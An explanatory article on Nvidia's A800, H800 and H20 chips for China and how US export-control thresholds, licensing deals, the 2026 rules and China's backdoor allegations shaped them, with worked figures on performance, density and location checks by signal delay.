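# Nvidia's China-specific chips (A800, H800, H20) and US export-control thresholds

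## The export thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

The A800, H800 and H20 are AI accelerators that the American company Nvidia made for sale in China, where US export controls have barred its leading models since October 2022. An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers use them for training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Performance depends on calculation speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own attached memory. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters because large models need many accelerators working together.

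The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. ECCN 3A090, an entry in its control list, defines the advanced computing chips that need an export licence. BIS reviews most applications to export these chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant shows grounds for an exception.

The trade and the press use "China-specific" for an accelerator altered from a global model to meet the export limits in force at the time. The term is not a legal category, because the entry describes chips by numbers and names no product. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described a GPU as "China specific" in November, and *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) used "made-for-China chips" in December.

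### The test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created ECCN 3A090 in a rule that it released on 7 October of that year. Its stated purpose was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for surveillance. A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions together:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and
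- a processing performance of 4,800 or more, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length puts the different formats on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

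The way BIS counted performance and bandwidth shaped what Nvidia did next. BIS takes the highest performance that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so anyone can work out a chip's status from its data sheet. It uses the rate for "dense" tables of numbers. Nvidia's recent chips can run twice as fast when half the entries in a table are zero, by skipping the zeros, a feature called sparsity. Data sheets often quote this doubled rate, which has to be halved for export purposes. Bandwidth was the sum over all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding traffic to and from volatile memory, so a chip's memory bandwidth did not affect its status. The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so a cap that the customer could lift by reprogramming the chip would not have exempted it.

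That month, Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, told exporters that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly, to reach only the most advanced chips and disturb commerce as little as possible (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Requiring a chip to meet both conditions served that aim, but it also let a manufacturer take a chip out of the entry by changing a single number.

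The limits were close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used data-centre accelerator. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 bits gives 4,992, four per cent over the limit. NVLink, Nvidia's own link between GPUs, runs at exactly 600 GB/s on the A100. The newer H100 exceeded both limits by a wide margin. In a question at the briefing, an exporter mentioned letters that BIS had sent to Nvidia and its rival AMD some weeks earlier, imposing licence requirements on particular chips, and noted that the companies had publicly named the A100 and H100 among them. Kendler declined to comment on individual letters.

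### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s and its computing power unchanged. Its processing performance score of 4,992 was still above the limit, but its bandwidth was below the threshold, so it needed no licence.

Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's interconnect to fit under the export threshold, as it had done with the A100 to make the A800. Published figures for the H800's interconnect disagree, with some giving 300 GB/s and others 400 GB/s. The best evidence is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who built a large cluster of these chips. It states that Nvidia reduced NVLink bandwidth from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. A Lenovo Press product guide also lists 400 GB/s for the plug-in card version of the H800. Elsewhere,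 the DeepSeek paper uses a figure of 200 GB/s, which is most likely the same link measured in one direction, since the paper also quotes a one-way figure for a later Nvidia system. The export test counted both directions, so 400 GB/s is the relevant figure.

Lenovo's listing also includes the card's standard PCIe connection to the rest of the server, rated at 128 GB/s. The 600 GB/s limit applied to all inputs and outputs together. NVLink's 400 GB/s and PCIe's 128 GB/s add up to 528 GB/s, which left Nvidia 72 GB/s below the limit.

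DeepSeek's engineers report that Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, again to comply with regulations. Scientific simulation relies on that format, but AI hardly uses it. The reduction did not affect the chip's status under 3A090, because BIS uses a chip's highest score across all formats. In the short formats used for AI, the H800 kept the H100's full speed, which put it at more than three times the performance limit.

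### Why BIS rewrote the test

On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a replacement rule. In the preamble, it explained that it had studied the first year of controls, using open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence, and had learned that certain uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS did not name the A800 or H800 in the preamble, but the description fits them, and Martin reported that the update was meant to capture Nvidia's chips for China.

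BIS made two changes to the test. One removed interconnect bandwidth as a parameter, so a processing performance of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under control. Chips could no longer avoid control through reduced interconnect bandwidth, as the A800 and H800 had. In one reply to public comments, BIS stated that the revised entry retains the bandwidth measure, but the adopted text of 3A090 does not include it.

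The other change was a limit on performance density, the amount of processing performance per square millimetre of chip. With a limit on total performance alone, a buyer could buy a larger number of smaller chips and combine them into a system as powerful as one made of restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the density threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

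The rule also extended BIS's licence requirement to more countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

### Total processing performance and performance density

Exporters had complained that the 2022 formula was ambiguous. It relied on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined and which the industry uses in more than one way. It also took the bit length from the longest input or output, which left room for argument over a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the results in a longer format. BIS accepted the criticism and replaced the formula with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

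TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the multiply-accumulate operation D = A × B + C, the basic step in multiplying matrices. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts that step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the rate printed on the data sheet, and TPP is that rate times the bit length. The bit length now depends only on the inputs to the multiplication. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest TPP counts. As before, the rate is for dense matrices.

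Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in every modern accelerator. It excludes memory dies in the same package, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding memory.

With these two measures the Bureau of Industry and Security defined two tiers of controlled chips:

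| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A die of 811 mm², about the size of the H100's, has a density of 5.92 when its TPP is 4,800. If a manufacturer split that design into two half-size chips, each with a TPP of 2,400, both would stay under the limit on total performance, but their density would still be 5.92, high enough for 3A090.a to cover them. The same holds for a split into three. A split into four would give each chip a TPP of 1,200, and 3A090 does not apply at all below 1,600. BIS presumably judged that chips so small were too awkward to combine in large numbers, though the preamble does not explain the 1,600 figure.

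The 3A090.b tier covers chips that BIS considered less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". For these chips, and for consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies the government of a planned sale to China, and the government decides within 25 days whether the sale may proceed without a licence. Consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from 3A090.

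Later amendments did not change the thresholds. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) moved most other destinations into a separate exception that requires no notice, and kept the NAC exception for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that February, has the same TPP and density thresholds as the 2023 rule.

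### Seven chips against the two tests

Nvidia had replacements nearly ready when BIS published the new rule. Three weeks later, Patel and colleagues reported that samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, already existed and that mass production would begin within a month. Tom's Hardware later found a reseller's listings that gave their 8-bit rates as 296, 239 and 193 trillion operations per second. Multiplying each rate by eight gives the chip's TPP. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and dividing that by its die area of 814 mm² gives a density of 2.9.

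The table applies both tests to these chips and to the four earlier ones. Its H100 and H800 entries are for the modules Nvidia sells for large servers. Lenovo lists the plug-in H800 card at 3,026 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is 1,513 trillion without sparsity, or a TPP of 12,104, which leads to the same result.

| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
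|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Controlled | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Free | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Free | Free |
| L20 | none | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Free | Free |
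| L2 | none | 1,544 | 295 | 5.24 | Free | Free |

The three newer chips pass the 2023 test by small margins, each under a different limit. At the H20's density, a TPP of 2,400 would trigger 3A090.b, and the chip's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below that. The L20 has a TPP above 1,600, so its density must stay below 3.2, and it is 3.14. This density limit is the one that constrains the L20, whose TPP is far below the 4,800 threshold that Guru3D, a hardware news site, linked to its design. The L2 is a small chip with a density far above 3.2, and it avoids the controls only because its TPP of 1,544 is below the floor of 1,600. Three such results seem unlikely to be chance, and Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

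The H20 also exposes a limitation of the density measure. BIS aimed the measure at small chips with high performance for their size, but the H20 has a die as large as the H100's and about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. The measure counts the whole die area, including any part that contributes nothing to performance, so slowing down a large chip lowers its density as well as its TPP. This method is expensive because each H20 uses a full-sized piece of advanced silicon, but it complies with the rule.

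### What the 2023 limits did not cover

TPP and density both measure peak computing performance. The 2023 test did not limit how fast a chip could move data, and Nvidia gave the H20 high memory and interconnect bandwidth. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, which Guru3D noted was more than the H100's. Its NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's. BIS caught the H800 by dropping the interconnect condition, but this also removed Nvidia's reason to cut interconnect bandwidth in the next chip.

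This matters most for inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens to avoid repeating work. Zhao and colleagues explain that the chip must fetch these results from memory at each step but performs only a few calculations on each byte. The processing units are therefore idle much of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. A chip that has lost most of its TPP but none of its memory bandwidth may lose little speed on such work, and Patel and colleagues expected one of the new chips to beat the H100 at inference by over 20 per cent.

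Interconnect bandwidth can also be the bottleneck, particularly for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through a few specialised sub-networks spread over many chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that links of 50 GB/s would cap that model's output at about 67 tokens per second. With 900 GB/s in each direction, twice the H20's bandwidth, the cap would rise to about 1,200, though they present this higher figure as purely theoretical.

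Memory bandwidth later became part of the licensing rules. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it set ceilings of 6,500 GB/s for memory bandwidth and 21,000 for TPP.

On 2 December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, responded to the new chips with a warning at a defence conference in California. If a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" and the result still enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Martin reported that she also complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets, and asked Congress for more. Nvidia replied that it was following "the government's clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023).

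The two statements reflect different ideas of what a threshold is. Nvidia treated a published number as the limit of what it was allowed to sell. Raimondo treated it as a proxy for a capability she meant to deny China, and was ready to change it whenever a chip under the threshold provided that capability. She did not change it for the H20, which Nvidia began selling in China in early 2024. The US government did not require a licence for the chip until April 2025, under the next administration.

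## Sales by licence: the H20, the revenue share and the H200

### The April 2025 notice

Nvidia could export the H20 to China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government privately told the company that it now needed one. The requirement covered exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed the terms in a securities filing and said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308.

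The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 still passed the 2023 test, which did not include either, and BIS did not amend ECCN 3A090. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter, as it had for the A100 and H100 in 2022, but this time it did not follow the letter with a published rule. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, and 1,700 GB/s for the sum. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s.

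Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived. It first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, then booked $4.5 billion because it was able to reuse some of the materials. In its quarterly report that May, Nvidia warned that it might be unable to design a competitive data-centre chip for China that the US government would approve. Its earlier method of designing chips for China had depended on knowing in advance which chips needed no approval.

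### The July reversal and the 15 per cent share

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again, and that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the decision was part of a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. These reasons had little to do with supercomputers. The chip had not changed since April, but the government was now willing to bargain over the licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some members of Congress objected to negotiating export-control terms with China in this way.

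President Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would pay the United States 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded him to accept less.

Lawyers saw two obstacles to the 15 per cent share. Article I of the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge that exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value. The Court held that the charge was a tax, not a fee, because it did not track the services an exporter used. The 15 per cent share looks much the same, since it rises with the price of the chips and pays for no service. Calling it a fee does not help, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which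 BIS issues licences, prohibits fees in connection with licence applications.

Nvidia could not sell the chip without the government's permission, which makes it hard to defend the payment as voluntary and therefore neither a tax nor a fee. The deal had better protection in practice, because the obvious plaintiffs were the two companies that would pay, and both wanted the licences. The administration offered no developed legal theory in public. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested extending the model to other industries.

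The government granted some H20 licences in August, but by the end of the month Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, so there was no revenue to share. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia reported that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned investors that a demand for a percentage could expose the company to litigation. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that her company was prepared to pay the 15 per cent on MI308 sales. It is unclear whether either company has ever paid it.

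### The RTX Pro 6000D and the B30A

While it was unclear whether Nvidia could sell the H20 in China, the company worked on two replacements that took opposite approaches to the export controls. Both were based on Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's.

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to need no licence. It uses ordinary graphics memory instead of the faster stacked memory in the H20, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s. That is 2 GB/s below the limit reported in April, if that report is right. Nvidia had also designed the A800 and the H20 to stay under the export limits, but the new card had only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, which was the H20's main attraction. Chinese companies showed little interest, and in September China's internet regulator told the largest of them to stop buying it.

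The B30A was a much stronger chip, and Nvidia could sell it only with a licence. Reuters reported that it would have half the computing power of the B300, then Nvidia's best accelerator, and would keep both stacked memory and NVLink. Half a B300 would have a TPP of roughly 30,000, about six times the 3A090 threshold and nearly twice the H100's TPP. Trump said in August that he might accept a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent of its performance removed, but by early November he had decided against the B30A. The news site The Information reported that the White House had told federal agencies it would not allow the sale.

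### The H200 decision and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is a global product rather than a China-specific chip, and Nvidia did not have to alter it. It combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. Trump wrote that sales would take place "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", though Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) noted a month later that it was unclear what this meant. He also wrote that 25 per cent would go to the United States (Roll Call, 2026).

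The decision met resistance in Trump's own party. *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* (Roy, 2025) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to explain it. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to tighten controls on such exports.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence because the rule did not raise the 3A090 thresholds. But BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below its ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth.

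| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. A Chinese buyer therefore gains much more in training, which depends heavily on calculation speed, than in the parts of inference limited by memory bandwidth.

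In 2023 Nvidia designed the H20 to fit a limit that BIS had already published. In 2026 BIS instead fitted the limit to existing chips. It named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips it intended to allow, and set the TPP ceiling 0.4 per cent above the MI325X's score. The B30A, with a TPP of around 30,000, would have been well above that ceiling.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a long list of facts. The main ones, as the Bureau of Industry and Security sets them out, are these:

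- **US supply.** Exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The total sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers of the same product.
- **Buyer screening.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or to weapons programmes. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers, so that barred parties cannot rent the chips remotely.
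- **Remote users.** The exporter must list any cloud customers from China and six other countries. A cloud provider may not pass on the weights (the learned parameters) of models trained on the chips to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- **Independent testing.** A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no financial stake in the deal, must confirm each shipment's specifications. It may test a sample from each batch, but it must do so on US soil.

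The supply condition rules out case-by-case review for any new China-specific chip that needs a licence, whatever its performance, an effect that BIS does not discuss. The condition caps shipments at half of the same product's US sales since launch. A chip designed only for China has no US sales, so its cap is zero. The H200 has ample room under the cap because Nvidia had been selling it in the US since 2024.

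BIS and the other reviewing agencies can refuse a licence even to an exporter that meets every condition. An application without the certifications is still subject to the presumption of denial.

### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped to China from anywhere else, and chips bound for Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau, remain under the presumption of denial. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to cross the Pacific to the United States and then cross it again to reach China under the new policy.

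A shipment goes through these steps:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia or its agent imports them into the United States.
2. The importer pays a 25 per cent tariff on their value at the US border.
3. An independent laboratory checks a sample against the specifications in the licence application, and the exporter sends its certificate to BIS.
4. The exporter ships the chips to the Chinese customer named in the licence.

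The tariff comes from a separate presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation taxes chips within narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth that include the H200 and the MI325X, but exempts chips imported for American data centres. In practice, the tariff falls largely on chips that only pass through the United States.

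The government meant to use the tariff to collect the 25 per cent that Trump had announced. The tariff differs legally from the 15 per cent share in the two respects that had caused trouble. First, it is a tax on imports rather than exports. The Constitution bans export taxes but expressly allows import duties, and Congress has delegated some of its power to impose them to the president. Second, the tariff is not formally a licence fee, because customs officers collect it under a different statute when the chips arrive, and BIS charges nothing for the application. The tariff also applies to the value declared on entry, whereas the 15 per cent applied to revenue from the Chinese customer.

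The government's position is much stronger than it was in August 2025, and form counts for a good deal in tax law. A critic could still argue that the tariff is in substance an export tax collected early, because the chips enter the United States only to meet a licence requirement before they are exported. Nvidia said in its quarterly report of August 2026 that the licences require an inspection in the United States and that "as a result" the chips are subject to the tariff. A court that looked past the form might accept the critic's argument.

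Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to.

### What BIS approved

Individual licence terms are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868.

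The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
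| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

The repeated figure reflects a cap in the US terms, which Quartz (2026) reported in May as 75,000 chips per approved company. The records suggest the cap was looser than that, since ByteDance and Tencent, counting their subsidiaries, each obtained the full amount from both suppliers. In total TPP, 75,000 H200s equal about 500,000 H20s.

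Mast's committee drew attention to approvals for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule excludes "military end users" as the export regulations define them and does not mention the Pentagon's list, so a company on the list can still qualify. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

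These figures are for approved sales, which BIS's tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark as "Approved, not shipped". Approvals continued after that date, and Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE was among the latest recipients. Few chips shipped, mainly because of Chinese restrictions, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on H200 inventory and purchase commitments in the first half of its 2027 financial year.

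### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company does not need to import a chip to use it. It can rent time on one in another country, and until late 2026 the chip controls did little to stop this if the data centre's owner was not Chinese. BIS addressed the gap in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Mast released the licence records. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, an unusual origin for an export control. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

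Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Dividing by the TPP of each chip converts this into hardware:

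- 12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,068 H20s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

The H20 figure only indicates scale, because the rule applies to chips under 3A090 and related entries, and the H20's TPP is too low for 3A090. The figure that matters to a data centre is 758 H200s, which fill only about 95 servers at eight chips each. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP per chip, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. The threshold is also about one per cent of the 75,000 chips that BIS was willing to let a single company import into China.

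The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, not to the size of the site. An operator with 10,000 H200s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit, but not 800. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance workloads as a single system. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive needs a licence once those customers' use exceeds the limit.

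BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, saying they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption may matter a lot to companies such as ByteDance, whose main business depends on these systems.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts US-headquartered companies from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) describes the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider some of the document's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Data centres that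 already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January.

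## China's response: backdoor allegations, location checks and import limits

### The summons of July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, seventeen days after the company announced it would resume H20 sales. In a public notice, the CAC alleged that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, which Chinese commentators call 芯片后门 ("chip backdoors"). According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC justified the allegation by saying that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

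The CAC named neither the lawmakers nor the experts. The first ground probably refers to a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, which DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) mentions in its account of the summons. The reference to shutdown resembles a plan that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, described to Reuters the same month. Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. A week before the summons, the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that proposed using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips, and the mention of existing features probably did not ease Chinese officials' concerns.

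None of this shows that anyone can track an H20 or shut it down from outside. Nvidia could build a mature technology into a chip, but that does not mean it has. The CAC published no technical evidence with its notice, such as a specific flaw or a test result, and none is publicly known to have appeared since. Chinese specialists spoke conditionally at the time. For example, in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, discussed what would happen "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

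The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit "relevant proof materials", as Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) translates the phrase. The demand is hard to satisfy because Nvidia cannot easily prove that a chip does nothing beyond what its documentation describes.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The larger commercial risk was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company within two months, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

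Nvidia told China Daily the next day that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position at length in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Jensen Huang repeated the denial later in August, according to 德正 (2025). A manufacturer's denial is weak evidence, but the CAC has offered no public evidence for its allegation.

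### Tracking, shutdown and hidden access

Three capabilities are conflated in the dispute. Location reporting reveals a chip's approximate location. Remote disabling lets someone stop the chip from working. A backdoor, in the strict sense, is hidden access that lets an outsider read data or issue commands without the owner's knowledge. A chip can have any one of these without the others.

| Capability | Cotton's bill, as introduced | Nvidia's position |
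|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Required | Offers software that can indicate it |
| Disabling remotely | Not required | Denies that its chips allow it, and opposes it |
| Hidden access | Not required | Denies that it exists, and opposes it |

Reber opposed remote disabling and hidden access, arguing that a kill switch wired into a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and the owner could not remove. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the access itself undermined users' trust. But Reber supported monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent, and he distinguished a kill switch from optional features such as "find my phone".

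His statement therefore did not rule out Nvidia offering location reporting as software. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

American supporters of location checks make a similar distinction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the software would be transparent and under the chip owner's control. It also points out that the bill rules out any reading that would require functions "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.)

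Foster, however, said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a check before it could connect. Any chip that failed the check would in effect be disabled remotely. Foster's plan supports the CAC's fear of shutdown more than Cotton's bill does, although neither is evidence about the H20.

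### Measuring location by signal delay

Checking a chip's location does not require a GPS receiver. A server at a known place can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 200,000 km/s × 0.01 s = 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each server gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

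The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects this method to locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A signal in fibre takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel 50 miles and back, and about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 20 miles and back. Such precision requires a server close to the chip and very little delay from the equipment between them.

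Export enforcement often needs much less precision. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a signal in fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 km away and cannot be in China. The result would not show whether the chip was in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

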